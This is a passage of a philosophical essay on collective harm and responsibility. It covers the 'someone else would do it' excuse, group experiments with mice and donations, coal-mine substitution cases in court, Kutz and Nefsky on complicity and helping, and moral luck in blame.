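Suppose that ten chemists could do the job and all ten disapprove of it. Each is willing to take it because they believe, correctly, that one of the others would. The laboratory fills the post, and a chemist who wishes the weapon didn't exist creates it. If all ten had refused, there would be no weapon.

Governments and companies can make the same argument. In October 2016 Boris Johnson, then Britain's foreign secretary, opposed a motion in Parliament to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia. He said that other Western countries would happily take Britain's place, with fewer scruples. This is George's argument, including the keener rival. Ministers in those other countries could have said the same about Britain, and AI companies can say it about their competitors. Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped to conceal Enron's losses, said that if he had refused,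 the company would have found another finance chief, but he did not think this excused him.

A defender of the argument can reply that it was never meant to show that the weapon is acceptable. Each chemist could choose only who would make the weapon, but the ten together could have prevented it, so we should condemn the group and not the individual. Chappell says something similar about harms that other people are certain to cause whatever I do.

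The reply is convincing if the other nine are determined to take the job whatever George does. It is less convincing if they would take it only because they expect one another to. In that case each would refuse if he expected the rest to refuse, so the group is stable both when all ten are willing and when none is. No chemist can move the group from one state to the other alone, but a pledge or a professional code might. A chemist therefore has a reason to ask his colleagues before treating their willingness as fixed. If he never asks, his claim that he had no choice is weaker, because he could have tried to find out whether the group had a choice.

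### What people do with the excuse

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) tested how people behave when they can tell themselves that their choice will probably not matter. In the main experiment, 124 people each decided alone about one mouse. They could take €10 and have the mouse gassed, or take nothing and let it live. Another 128 people decided in groups of eight, without knowing what the others chose. Anyone who chose to kill received €10, and a single such choice killed all eight of the group's mice.

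The researchers expected a few people's willingness to kill the mice to lead others to kill too. In their model, a person who cares about consequences kills if €10 exceeds the value he places on the mice's lives multiplied by the probability that his refusal would save them. If he thinks there is a one in four chance that the other seven will all refuse, he takes the money even if the lives are worth nearly €40 to him. A few people who would kill for €10 in any case reduce everyone else's chance of saving the mice, so some of the others switch to killing too, which reduces the chance further.

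In the groups, 58.6 per cent of people chose to kill, compared with 46.0 per cent of those who decided alone. If deciding in a group made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in 25. Every group contained somebody who chose to kill, so all their mice died. The less likely people thought it was that the other seven in their group had all refused, the more likely they were to choose killing. Still, 17.9 per cent of those who put their chance of saving the mice at zero turned down the money.

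This design is closer to overdetermination than to George's case, since several people in a group could choose to kill at the same time. The experimenters, however, did have a real replacement excuse. A laboratory had bred the mice for research, but they turned out to be unsuitable, and it would normally have gassed them all. The experimenters could therefore truthfully say that every mouse that died would have died anyway, and that some lived because of the experiment. Participants learned about the mice's expected fate only afterwards.

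Falk and colleagues repeated the comparison with a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. Of those who decided alone, 39.7 per cent kept €10 for themselves instead. In groups of eight, where the charity received €120 only if all eight gave up their €10, 58.3 per cent kept the money, and no group made the donation. When the groups played again, that share rose by 12.5 percentage points, while it barely changed with repetition among those who decided alone.

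In a third version, 240 people chose one after another, each knowing what the earlier members of their group had done. This closely resembles the defence that the harm was already happening. Once one person had taken the money, the donation was lost, and about 95 per cent of those who came later took it too. It is hard to blame them, since refusing would have cost them €10 without helping any child. The first person in each group did not have that excuse, yet 43.3 per cent of them took the money in the first round and 76.7 per cent in the second, when most had already seen their group lose the donation once.

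In 2013, Falk and Szech published an earlier experiment with mice that seemed to show that markets erode moral values. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir replicated its main result but found that repeated play caused it, not the market. This criticism doesn't apply to the group experiment, which compares one decision made alone with one made in a group.

In *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) studied the replacement excuse in situations where a competitor may make a profitable deal that a conscientious person turns down. In a 2017 working paper version, they reported that people did not use the excuse when a social norm classified the selfish act as immoral, but that without such a norm, people were more inclined to act selfishly if somebody else could do so in their place. In the published version, they say only that the data are consistent with the possibility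 that a clear norm limits the excuse's effect.

However, Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, report that in an experimental market run by Ziegler and colleagues, moral values eroded completely when participants could use the excuse that someone else would do it if they didn't. They agreed with a norm against such behaviour but didn't follow it.

Danzer and Holzmann ran a survey experiment with 2,369 people in Germany. In one choice, participants could take a flight from Munich to Paris, which cost €85 and emitted 180 kg of carbon dioxide, or a train, which cost €110 and emitted 24 kg. For a fifth of the participants, the researchers carried out one choice, as either a cash payment or a donation to cut emissions. Some participants read that the flight would take place anyway and that someone else might take it if they didn't. Others read that their seat might remain empty.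 In preliminary results, both statements led more people to choose the flight, and the one about the empty seat had the larger effect. The two statements are opposite predictions about the seat, so whether they work as excuses can't depend on people having good evidence about a substitute. Danzer and Holzmann also point out that neither statement accounts for how lower demand could reduce emissions in the long run.

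### Coal that someone else would mine

Mining companies and the officials who license them call the same argument market substitution. If this coal stays in the ground, they say, another mine will supply the customers and the emissions will be the same. That conclusion holds only if other mines would replace all of the coal. If they would replace only 70 per cent, a mine whose coal releases ten million tonnes of carbon dioxide adds three million tonnes to the total.

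When the US Bureau of Land Management approved leases to expand several coal mines, it assumed that other suppliers would replace all of the coal if it refused. In *WildEarth Guardians v US Bureau of Land Management* (2017), a federal appeals court found that the bureau had no evidence that other suppliers could easily fill the gap, or that their coal would cost about the same. The court also called the assumption irrational, because it contradicts basic principles of supply and demand. If less coal is on sale, its price tends to rise, and customers buy less.

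The New South Wales Land and Environment Court (2019) followed that ruling when Gloucester Resources appealed against the refusal of its Rocky Hill mine, which would have produced coking coal for steelmaking. An expert for the company argued that if Australian mines didn't meet the demand, countries such as India and Indonesia would open new ones, possibly with weaker environmental rules. The judge, Brian Preston, replied that this was uncertain. India had taxed coal and tightened its pollution controls, and developing countries might follow Australia's example and refuse new mines. Whether other coal could replace Rocky Hill's would also depend on its price, on which the company had offered no evidence.

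Preston found, as the experts had agreed, that existing and approved Australian mines could meet the likely demand for coking coal, and he used this finding to reject the claim that mining would move abroad. But if those mines had coal to spare, they might have supplied Rocky Hill's customers themselves, which would also be substitution.

He also argued, without relying on evidence about the market, that a mine with an unacceptable environmental impact does not become acceptable because a "hypothetical and uncertain" alternative might have the same impact. If this is a point about uncertainty, it shows only that p is less than one, and a utilitarian would say that a 70 per cent chance of replacement still removes much of the reason to refuse the mine. If it is a point of principle, it rejects the whole comparison, so that the court judges the mine by its own emissions. That would be a strange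 rule for George, but it makes more sense for officials who decide on one mine after another. If each of them assumes that another mine will open anyway, they will approve every mine and so make the assumption true.

The Hague Court of Appeal had used similar reasoning in 2018, when the Dutch government argued that it could not solve climate change alone. In a passage that Preston quoted, the court rejected this argument because it would let every state excuse itself by pointing to the others' inaction.

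A court's refusal can also influence later decisions. According to a commentary on the *Gloucester Resources case*, a New South Wales planning commission rejected the large Bylong coal project in September 2019 for similar reasons.

In June 2024, the UK Supreme Court ruled in *Finch v Surrey County Council* that planners must assess the emissions from burning a well's oil before they approve the well. That September, the High Court in London quashed permission for a coal mine at Whitehaven in Cumbria. The developer had claimed that its coal would replace American coal, so the mine would cause no net increase in emissions, and the judge held that this assumption was legally flawed. For the claim to be true, American mines would have had to cut their production by as much as the new mine produced. They would be unlikely to do that unless the new coal lowered the price, and steelmakers would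 tend to buy more coal at a lower price.

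## Taking part, complicity, and helping without making a difference

Suppose the Whitehaven developer had been right that its mine would not increase emissions. Some philosophers think this would not clear the people who ran it. They reject premise 1 of the bandits' argument and hold that a person can be morally accountable for taking part in a harm, even if he makes nothing worse.

### Kutz and the crews over Dresden

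Christopher Kutz (2000) defends a view of this kind in *Complicity*. One of his central examples is the Allied air raid on Dresden in February 1945, which involved roughly a thousand bombers and thousands of men. A firestorm was already burning when many of the crews dropped their bombs, and Kutz thought that any one man, or even any one plane, made a negligible contribution. A navigator who arrived late could say that the city would have burned without him, and so could almost everyone else on the raid. If people are accountable only for the difference they make, almost nobody who flew over Dresden is accountable for its destruction.

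Kutz instead proposes a complicity principle. People who intentionally take part in what others do are accountable for it, and for the harm the group does together, however little difference each of them made. The navigator is therefore accountable for the whole burning of Dresden rather than a thousandth of it.

Parfit left it unclear whose acts belong to a set that together does harm. Kutz's test is whether a person acts with the intention of doing his part in a joint project. Nefsky illustrates this with a sandcastle. If you are building one and I fill a bucket with water to wet the sand, I am building it with you, but not if I mean to pour the water over your head. The navigator passes the test if he intends to do his job in the raid, even if he hates the idea of killing civilians.

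But someone can be accountable, in Kutz's sense, without having done wrong, as in his example of the picnic and the ruined flowers. That example may not settle the navigator's case, because he knew what the raid would do, whereas the friend fetching the drinks couldn't have expected any damage. The navigator also knew, though, that his joining the raid wouldn't make it worse, and Nefsky doubts that this kind of shared authorship is enough to make his own act wrong.

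She also questions whether a person can do his part in a project by doing something useless. Suppose a torturer is offered fifty dollars to turn the dial one notch, and agrees only after working out that one notch makes no difference to the victim's pain. He intends to earn the money without making anyone worse off, which is hard to describe as intending to contribute to torture.

Kutz sometimes allows that a person can take part without being useful. A dancer's steps are part of a tango because they make up the dance, and an IBM employee wears a dark suit because the company expects it. This looser sense of taking part fits the navigator, whose orders give him a part in the raid even if his plane's bombs land on rubble. It doesn't help with Parfit's water cart. If pouring in my pint counts as taking part only because it expresses support for the thirsty men, I could express the same support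 by wearing a T-shirt with a slogan and drinking the water myself. Nefsky calls this the disconnect problem. A reason to add water has to favour that over other gestures, because only water can relieve the men's thirst.

### Drivers and shoppers

Most people who warm the climate have no joint project. In *Climate Change, Consequentialism, and Difficulties for the Participation-Adjusted Utility Solution*, Gruber imagines Danny, who takes the long way home in his SUV because he likes driving, and Franny, who flies to Maui on holiday. Neither intends to do anything with the other, and almost nobody wants the climate to change. Kutz accepts that many harms are "unstructured" in this way.

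Nefsky considers extending Kutz's view to the choice not to drive. Drivers don't pollute together in Kutz's sense, but they could join a project of polluting less, and perhaps that gives each of them a reason to leave the car at home. This extension brings back the earlier difficulty, because if one driver's restraint achieves nothing, it's unclear why it should count as his part in reducing pollution.

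Appealing to fairness runs into the same problem. The philosopher Garrett Cullity argued that when a group ought to do something and most of its members are doing it, the rest should do their share. Nefsky imagines several people pushing a car uphill, one of whom, Small, has the muscles of a two-year-old. However hard he pushes, the car goes no faster and the others' work gets no easier. It would be odd to tell Small that fairness requires him to push, since he can't contribute anything by pushing. He should do something useful instead if he can. Cullity's argument also doesn't explain why anyone should act first, because nobody is taking advantage of other people's efforts until some of them have made an effort.

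These examples suggest that the bandits' argument is a problem for other moral theories as well as consequentialism. Nefsky points out that giving away water to no purpose seems wasteful rather than generous, so a virtuous person might not do it. Similarly, Kant's ethics condemns a policy of refusing to help people in need, but keeping my pint fits that policy only if adding it would help.

### A clerk who joins late

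People can also assist a wrong without sharing its aim. In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin (2013) treat complicity as coming in degrees and set out the factors that make it more or less blameworthy. Suppose a ministry has spent a year driving a minority from its homes, and a clerk now takes a job there stamping expulsion orders. Here are Lepora and Goodin's four main factors and how joining late might affect each.

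| Factor | What raises it | The clerk who joins after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Badness of the main wrong | More victims, or worse treatment of them | Lower, if only the expulsions still to come count |
| Responsibility for assisting | Acting voluntarily, knowing that one is assisting, and knowing that the programme is wrong | Probably higher, because everyone has seen what the orders are for |
| Extent of the contribution | Being essential, close to the harm or hard to reverse, or having a hand in the planning | Probably lower, because others made the plans and could do the stamping |
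| Shared purpose | Wanting what the main wrongdoers want | Low, if he only wants the salary |

Lepora and Goodin combine the factors roughly as follows:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the whole programme has a badness of 100. A clerk who joined on the first day thought he was processing a census, so his responsibility is 0.4, and he helped set up the office, so his contribution is 0.3. Multiplying the three numbers gives 12. The latecomer knows exactly what he is doing, so his responsibility is 0.9, but his contribution is only 0.15, which gives 13.5. If neither man shares the ministry's purpose, these are their totals, and the latecomer's is slightly higher.

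But if 60 per cent of the expulsions were over before he arrived, and we count only the remaining 40 units, his total drops to 5.4. That seems the right way to count, because he can't have contributed to expulsions that were already over. Kutz's principle needs a similar limit. The navigator may share responsibility for the whole raid, but it would be strange to hold him accountable for an earlier raid by crews he had never met.

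How essential the clerk is depends on what we imagine might have gone differently. The ministry doesn't need him if ten other clerks are free to do the stamping, but it may if half of them might resign or fall ill. Lepora and Goodin allow for this by considering both whether a contribution is strictly indispensable and whether it would be necessary in some reasonably likely way the wrong could come about. So the clerk can't escape blame just by showing that a colleague could have done the stamping.

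The scale is useful for comparing people, though no one could defend the exact numbers. It also explains why "it was already happening" can count against someone, since the longer a wrong has gone on, the harder it is to join unknowingly.

### Helping while the outcome is open

Nefsky's own solution, set out in "How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference" (2017), is that an act can be useful without making a difference. Her example is Drops of Water, the version of Parfit's water cart in which ten thousand donors each give a pint to be shared among ten thousand thirsty men. She assumes, contrary to Barnett's argument, that the extra drop each man gets from one pint never changes how he feels. Yet together the pints relieve a great deal of suffering, and each may be part of what relieves it.

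Being part of the cause isn't enough, though, because a cause can be superfluous. In *What Is the Point of Helping?*, Fanciullo retells her example of a driver who finds a parking meter already paid until six o'clock, when parking becomes free, but puts in more money anyway. A policeman later sees time left on the meter and moves on. The driver's coins are part of the reason he didn't write a ticket, but they were pointless because she was never at risk of a ticket for lack of coins.

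Nefsky's condition excludes such cases. Under this condition, an act of kind X that could be part of what causes an outcome Y could help to bring about Y if and only if, at the time of acting, Y might still fail to occur, at least partly because there are too few acts of kind X.

Y must also be possible, since nobody can help to bring about something that can't happen. *The problem of collective impact: why helping doesn't do the trick* (Asker, 2023) spells this out as a second condition, that Y might occur at least partly because there are enough such acts.

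The same test applies to harms. A torturer's press could help to put the victims in severe pain if, when he presses, they might still escape it because too few others press. Once severe pain is certain, another press can't help to bring it about. Nefsky (2023) develops this into a distinction between open and closed cases in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*. She imagines that Bill Gates has a perfectly reliable machine that will top up the water cart after everyone has had a chance to pour. The men will get all the water they can use whatever the donors do, so the case is closed. She thinks people have additional or stronger reasons to add their pints when no such machine exists.

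Whether a harm is already certain depends on how we describe it. Some damage from climate change is now certain, but how much worse it gets is not, even though climate change is already happening. A torturer could likewise choose the description that suits him. After 900 presses, the victims may be certain to suffer severe pain, but not the still worse pain that another hundred presses would bring. For his defence to work, he has to show that no morally significant increase in their pain still depends on how many people press.

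Nefsky doesn't claim that her account covers every case. She finds it intuitive that the last torturer has some reason not to turn the dial, even if the full harm is already inevitable. But she regards that as a separate problem, which also arises for George the chemist and for a man who shoots someone whom another gunman is certain to kill at the same moment. In her view, people who look for a single answer to both problems confuse the question of preventing avoidable harm with the question of why anyone should refuse to take part in a harm that nobody can avoid.

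### Machines, accidents and single drops

Fanciullo tests the account by replacing the other donors with a machine that will release either 9,999 pints into the cart or none. You are as confident that it will release the water as you were that enough donors would pour theirs. Adding your pint seems pointless, because whether the thirsty men get relief depends on the machine. Yet they might still go without relief for lack of water, as in the original case.

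Nefsky could answer that a machine doesn't act, so the danger is not a lack of *acts* of pouring. Fanciullo imagines 9,999 machines, each as likely to release one pint as the corresponding donor was to pour one. Your pint would do exactly what it did before, but on this answer it could no longer help, even if everyone else on earth were in the desert and would die without the water. In another variation, the other people don't intend to give anything, but the floor is slippery, and each may fall and accidentally throw his water into the cart. These accidental throws would count as acts, so your pint could help after all. Fanciullo finds it hard to see why the two cases should differ in this way.

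Nefsky's simplest repair would be to talk about contributions instead of acts. That deals with the many machines and the slippery floor, but it also seems to give you a reason to pour when there is only the single machine. Anyone who agrees with Kagan that some drops make a difference can explain the single-machine case another way. The machine leaves the cart with either no water or 9,999 pints before you pour, so your pint matters only if the first or the 10,000th pint crosses a threshold. With many separate donors or machines, the total could fall almost anywhere, so your pint has more chances of crossing one. Nefsky can't use this explanation if she supposes that no drop ever makes a difference.

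Fanciullo tentatively suggests that the reason to pour comes from people's mutual willingness, where each person intends to contribute if enough others intend to do the same. This explains why the slippery floor seems different. But the thirsty men need water, and this suggestion makes their claim on me depend on the other donors' attitudes.

Asker's first objection is that Nefsky's account fails by a standard she applies to others. Nefsky objects that expected harm often gives people a reason too weak to outweigh a minor convenience. But she also says that the reason to help varies with how much the outcome matters, how large a contribution the act could make, and how far the outcome is still in doubt. For someone deciding whether to buy meat, the last two may be very small. Legislation or a new source of protein could do far more to reduce animal suffering than individual shoppers can,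 and too few shoppers may change their habits in time. The shopper then has only a small chance of making a small contribution, which looks much like the weak reason Nefsky criticised.

Nefsky might reply that helping starts out as a strong reason and never becomes that weak. Asker answers that a defender of expected harm could say the same about any chance of making a difference, however small. The fact that shoppers rarely know the facts doesn't help Nefsky either. If not knowing whether an act could help were enough to create a strong reason to do it, people could give themselves such a reason by staying ignorant.

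The second objection concerns the phrase "acts of kind X". If the kind is pouring in a whole pint, pouring in nine-tenths of a pint doesn't count. If it is pouring in water, a single drop counts, though ten thousand people who each gave a drop would supply only about one pint. Nefsky can reply that the reason to give a pint is much stronger, and Asker admits that this solves much of the problem. The first objection is more damaging, because it leaves ordinary shoppers and drivers in about the same position as the argument from expected harm did. Still, Asker grants that Nefsky's account also applies to cases without thresholds, if such cases exist.

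### Making an outcome more secure

Gunnemyr and Touborg (2022), in *Reasons for action*, look for a middle way between causing an outcome and making a difference to it. Roughly, they hold that I have a reason to do something if it makes a good outcome more secure. An outcome is more secure if more would have to change for it not to occur. Six people would have to switch sides to overturn a vote of 11 to 0, but only five to overturn a vote of 10 to 1. So each of the eleven makes the result more secure by voting with the rest, even though no single vote changes it.

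A harm can become more secure in the same way. If only one assassin fires, the victim would have lived had that assassin held back, but if two fire, both would have had to hold back. Each shot therefore leaves the victim further from safety. The thousandth torturer may also make the pain more secure, even when it is already practically certain, so this view might explain a reason for him not to press that Nefsky's condition leaves out.

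The philosophy directory PhilPeople summarises two objections by Frank Hindriks to a principle based on this account. The principle says that people have an obligation not to make a harm more secure, though other considerations can outweigh it. Hindriks thinks it is too flexible and gives the wrong verdicts when people are robustly unwilling to act differently. Suppose the other 999 torturers are fanatics. The possibility of their refusing is so remote that it's unclear whether one more press makes the victims' pain any harder to avert. The principle would then give the last man less reason to refuse because his colleagues are more determined. Gunnemyr and Touborg replied to both objections in 2024.

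Making a harm more secure clearly matters when someone may still intervene. An extra guard at a prison camp may never stop an escape, but he makes one less likely, which is an ordinary expected harm. If nobody is going to attempt an escape, the prisoners are just as badly off without him. Anyone who thinks his presence still counts against him needs to explain why safety that was never within reach should matter to the prisoners.

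### Who belongs to the group

In 2020, Jan Willem Wieland and Rutger van Oeveren offered a much simpler test of membership than Kutz's. They hold that a person takes part, whatever he intends, if he adds to a quantity that causes relief or harm when it becomes large enough, such as the pints in the cart or the tonnes of carbon dioxide in the air. On this view, Danny and Franny both take part, and each has a reason to stop.

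Nefsky replies with two examples in which an addition is plainly useless. In the first, two starving hikers reach a vending machine that sells granola bars for four dollars and gives no change. One passer-by puts in five dollars and another puts in ten, enough for three bars. A third passer-by has only a quarter, which would raise the total to $15.25, still enough for only three bars. On the simple test, she has a moral reason to put it in, because that would make her a member of the group that feeds the hikers.

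In the second example, two villains open the locks on a canal to drown a man who can't swim. You slip into the water to save him, and your body raises the level too little to affect him. Under the simple test, you are participating in his drowning. But it is hard to believe that the tiny rise in the water gives you any reason to stay on the bank, even one outweighed by your reason to save him.

Gruber finds that such tests also let in far too many people. If the group includes everyone who adds carbon dioxide to the air, it includes everyone who has ever breathed. A looser rule, on which any collection of acts counts as a group act, would blame people for the same act many times. Danny belongs to the group of all American emitters, to the group of all except Franny, and to millions of others that each leave out someone else. If he receives a share of the blame from each group, his drive home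 looks about as bad as the whole country's emissions.

Wieland revised the view in 2022 so that the reason not to take part grows stronger as the harm becomes more certain. Someone who joins late therefore has the strongest reason to hold back when holding back can't prevent anything. Nefsky thinks the revised view might acceptably explain why people should keep out of an inevitable harm, but not why they should prevent an avoidable one.

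*Participation and Collective Harm* (2024) claims to solve the problem of who counts as a member. It says the solution would rescue views based on participation and also make the duty to help bring about better outcomes more precise. Asker's objection about single drops suggests why the duty to help needs an account of membership too. I can't know whether an outcome may still fail because there are too few acts like mine unless I know which acts are like mine.

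### What is it to the victim?

Walsh grants that one person's contribution may not be superfluous, but denies that this is enough to oblige anyone to change how they live. The conclusion is roughly that collective harms require collective responsibility, and *Collective Impact* assigns the obligations to governments, regulators and those who profit from the harm. This sensibly picks out those who can do the most, but officials and shareholders also act in large groups, and an official who casts one vote among many can make the same excuse as the driver.

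A sceptic can go further and ask how participation affects the victim. Suppose a woman is trapped in a cellar in Dresden, and her street is already burning when the navigator's plane arrives. Nothing he does alters what happens to her, so if he turned back because he didn't want to be one of her killers, he would spare himself something without helping her.

One answer is that she has a complaint about how the navigator treats her as well as about how badly she fares. Barry and Øverland's argument about self-defence supports this, since it seems that she could justifiably do more to him than to a bystander to protect herself. If she survives, it also matters to her who owes her an apology, evidence or money, and Kutz's principle gives her a claim against the navigator that she doesn't have against a stranger. His participation can therefore matter to her after the raid, even if it gave him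 no way to spare her during it.

The sceptic can accept those debts and still doubt that she holds his taking part against him. She may instead resent his readiness to burn her city, and then she has the same complaint against a navigator who was just as ready but whose plane had engine failure on the runway.

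## Moral luck: when what others did fixes what my act does

The navigator whose engine failed on the runway killed nobody, and most people would blame him less than the one who bombed the woman's street, though only an engine fault separates them. If we are right to judge them differently, this is a case of moral luck, in which a person's blame or praise depends on something outside his control. The phrase comes from a 1976 paper by Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel's reply to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004), Williams expected it to sound like an oxymoron, since many people think that luck can't affect moral worth. Kant held that a good will would still shine like a jewel even if misfortune kept it from achieving anything.

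Williams's main example was a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who abandons his family for his art. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck*, Williams used him to argue that luck partly determines whether a decision was rationally justified. Thomas Nagel (1979), in *Moral Luck*, objected that this does not yet show that morality depends on luck. If success doesn't allow the painter to justify himself to other people, his satisfaction with the decision need not be a moral judgement. Nagel preferred examples like a truck driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and the driver can't stop, he will blame himself for the child's death. If no child appears, he has only the missed brake check to regret, though he was just as negligent.

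Two of the four kinds of luck that Nagel distinguished matter here. Luck in results concerns how a person's acts turn out, and circumstantial luck concerns the situations and choices he faces. The usual examples of luck in results involve a child in the road or a bird in the path of a bullet, but when many people contribute to a harm, the luck lies in what the others do. Nagel gives the example of Neville Chamberlain, who signed the Munich agreement. If Hitler had died of a heart attack after occupying the Sudetenland, Chamberlain would still have betrayed the Czechs by signing, but his signature would not have been the great moral disaster for which people remember it.

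### Three villagers and the control argument

Suppose three villages each have ten people and a lake like the one in Kagan's example. If six or more people in a village take an extra fish, the stock crashes and the village goes hungry. Mara, Nils and Petra live in different villages. Each takes one extra fish at night and is the last person in the village to do so. None of them knows how many neighbours have already taken one, and each reasonably thinks every number from zero to nine is equally likely.

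| Villager | Neighbours who took a fish | What happens to the stock | Marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 2 | Survives | 0 |
| Nils | 5 | Crashes because of his fish | 100 |
| Petra | 9 | Had already crashed | 0 |

Each of them ran a 1 in 10 risk of doing 100 units of harm, so the expected harm of each act was 10. It seems unfair to blame them differently for what their neighbours did. We can set out the argument for this as follows:

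1. People are to blame only to the extent that what we blame them for depends on factors under their control.
2. So two people who differ only in things beyond their control are equally to blame.
3. Whether a step falls short of a harm, tips the balance, adds to the harm or merely repeats it depends on what other people do, which the agent doesn't control.
4. So how much a person is to blame can't depend on the marginal contribution his step actually made.

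This argument means that Petra can't use the nine people who fished before her as a defence, because she didn't know about them when she took the same gamble as Nils. It also means that Nils is no more to blame than she is, even though his village would have had enough to eat if he had stayed at home. And Mara can't claim credit for having so few greedy neighbours.

Premise 3 needs qualifying because people sometimes influence one another. If Petra's neighbours fished because they had seen her do it the week before, the number nine was partly under her control.

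The argument also leaves open how much blame the three deserve. Hanna (2012), in *Moral Luck Defended*, makes this point about two would-be killers, only one of whom gets a clear shot. The two could be equally culpable and still less culpable than we usually take murderers to be. We could likewise treat Nils as leniently as Mara, or Mara as severely as Nils. It seems better to judge all three by the risk they ran. David Enoch gives the example of a basketball coach choosing who takes the last shot of a tied game. We can judge her choice by the odds she faced, whether or not the ball goes in. He thinks we have reason to judge people morally in the same way, because how well someone acted in his circumstances is a better guide to his future behaviour than how things turned out.

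### If results count after all

Hanna accepts premise 1 as a plausible account of why control matters, but denies that premise 2 follows from it. Michael Otsuka's view, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows how someone might accept the first without the second. He holds that a person is blameworthy only if he had enough control to remain entirely blameless, but that once he knowingly takes a risk, the harm that follows can increase his blame. Nils could have stayed at home, so on this view the harm that followed can increase his. Otsuka supports the view by comparing two owners whose dogs cross the path of a reckless driver. The owner whose dog dies can reasonably resent the driver more than the owner whose dog gets away can. A defender of premise 2 can reply that the greater resentment is understandable but not justified.

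Nagel argued that such judgements are more than passing reactions, because we can state them before we know the result. A parent rushing upstairs after leaving a baby in a running bath knows that she has done something awful if the baby has drowned and has merely been careless if not. Nagel thought that we judge cases like this by roughly multiplying the fault by the seriousness of the outcome.

Accepting luck in results doesn't settle how much Petra is to blame, because we still have to say which results count. Her village went just as hungry as Nils's, so if we multiply her fault by what happened there, she is as much to blame as he is. If we count only what she helped to cause, she escapes blame for the hunger by luck, because the stock had crashed before she cast her line. And if all ten people had taken their fish at the same moment, each catch might have been part of the cause although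 none was necessary. "I made no difference" would excuse them only if what counts is each person's marginal contribution. On that view, all ten would be lucky that so many others took part, and it is hard to see why that should improve anyone's moral record.

Matt Talbert argued in 2024 that results don't affect how blameworthy people are. He considers pairs of assassins, where how much each man contributed to the death depends on which theory of causation is correct. Someone who changes his mind about causation has no reason to change his mind about how wicked the assassins were. Talbert concludes that causal contribution doesn't affect the degree of blame, and therefore neither does the outcome. *Against resultant moral luck* (2022) also uses degrees of causation to argue against moral luck in results.

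### Attempts, successes and a penal lottery

Criminal law often gives great weight to results. Lewis, in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance*, imagines two gunmen, Dee and Dum, who are equally malicious and impose the same risk on their victims. Dee hits and Dum misses. The law executes Dee for murder but gives Dum a short prison sentence.

Lewis finds most justifications for this inadequate. Executing Dee doesn't deter successful murders in particular, because nobody who shoots to kill makes a separate choice about whether to succeed. Success is also poor evidence of a more determined attempt. Even if older criminals turned out to be more determined on average, Lewis says, nobody would think it just to punish attempts according to age.

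He then offers a justification of his own. Suppose we punish every attempted murder, successful or not, by making the criminal draw straws, with death for anyone who draws a short one. The risk matches the one he imposed on his victim, so a man who created an 80 per cent risk of death draws from eight short straws and two long ones. Lewis changes this scheme one step at a time:

- An official draws the straws before the trial.
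- Criminals who win the draw still serve a short sentence, so that people take the trial seriously.
- A re-enactment of the crime replaces the straws, and the criminal loses if the stand-in victim dies.
- The original crime serves as its own re-enactment.

The last version is the existing practice. Dee dies because his victim died, and Dum serves a short sentence because his lived. Lewis sees no difference in justice between any step and the next, so he concludes that the existing practice is just only if drawing straws is just. On this interpretation, Dee's success means only that he lost the draw and has nothing to do with his guilt. Lewis suspects that such a lottery is unjust, but he admits that he can't explain why.

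The villages could do the same by fining only those whose fish made a difference. When Nils decides to fish, he would face a 1 in 10 chance of the fine for imposing a 1 in 10 chance of famine, as Lewis's scheme requires. But the villagers can rig this lottery. If exactly six people take a fish, all six pay, since the stock would have survived if any one of them had not fished. If a seventh joins in, nobody pays. Six people who have already fished would therefore have a strong reason to recruit another, and the hungry would then receive nothing.

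The law doesn't have to work this way. The Model Penal Code, an influential American draft statute, sets the same punishment for attempting at least some offences as for completing them.

### To blame for more, or more to blame

Zimmerman, who denied that a second assassin reduces the first one's blame, accommodates some of the intuitions about luck without letting luck affect how blameworthy people are. He separates the scope of responsibility (what a person is responsible for) from its degree (how blameworthy the person is). On this view, Nils is responsible for the crash, while Mara and Petra are responsible only for taking a fish and running the risk, but all three are equally blameworthy.

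This would explain why Nils might owe his neighbours food when Petra doesn't. We might also expect him to feel worse. Williams used the term "agent-regret" for what a lorry driver feels when he kills a child through no fault of his own. It differs from what a bystander feels and may include wanting to make amends. Susan Wolf thinks there is a nameless virtue in taking responsibility for the consequences of one's acts beyond what justice requires. Nils would lack this virtue if he shrugged off the famine by pointing out that he was no worse than Petra.

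Michael Moore objects that once we accept that Nils should blame himself more, we no longer have a good reason to deny that he is more blameworthy. Moore is right if we expect Nils to blame himself, but his objection is less convincing if we expect Nils to help feed people instead, because he can owe them that help without having been more reckless than Petra.

### When the latecomer knows

Now suppose Petra did know the lake was ruined, because she had watched nine neighbours take their fish and had good evidence that the stock could not recover. She then differs from Nils in more than luck, because she chose to take a fish from a ruined lake and he chose to risk ruining one. The control argument therefore gives us no reason to blame them equally. Such knowledge can also count against someone. A villager who knows that exactly five others have fished, and takes a sixth fish anyway, has chosen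 to starve his village.

The certainty of a harm can reduce a person's blame if he knew of it when he acted, but not if he discovered it afterwards. Suppose a fourth villager, Olaf, has excellent evidence that nine people have fished when only five have. His fish causes the crash, yet the control argument has the awkward implication that he is no more to blame than the Petra who watched from the shore. I think we should accept this, since the alternative is to blame him for having been misled. But his blame then depends heavily on whether his evidence really was excellent. If he believed a rumour because he wanted a fish, we can blame him for the belief itself.

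One might still say that Petra was lucky to find a ruined lake. Perhaps she would have taken a fish whatever state the lake was in, and her act was harmless only because of what her neighbours had done. This is luck in her circumstances, and it raises the question of whether we should judge people by what they would have done in less fortunate ones.

### The officer and the emigrant

Nagel observed that a man who became a concentration camp officer might have lived harmlessly if the Nazis had never taken power, and that a man who left Germany for Argentina on business in 1930 might have become an officer if he had stayed. The Uehiro Centre's *The Luck of Oskar Groening* discusses the real case of the so-called bookkeeper of Auschwitz, who counted money taken from prisoners. Some philosophers suggest that Groening was unlucky to have had the opportunity to join the SS in 1942, and that this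 should affect how we judge him. An officer who arrives at a camp already in operation can also say that other people started it.

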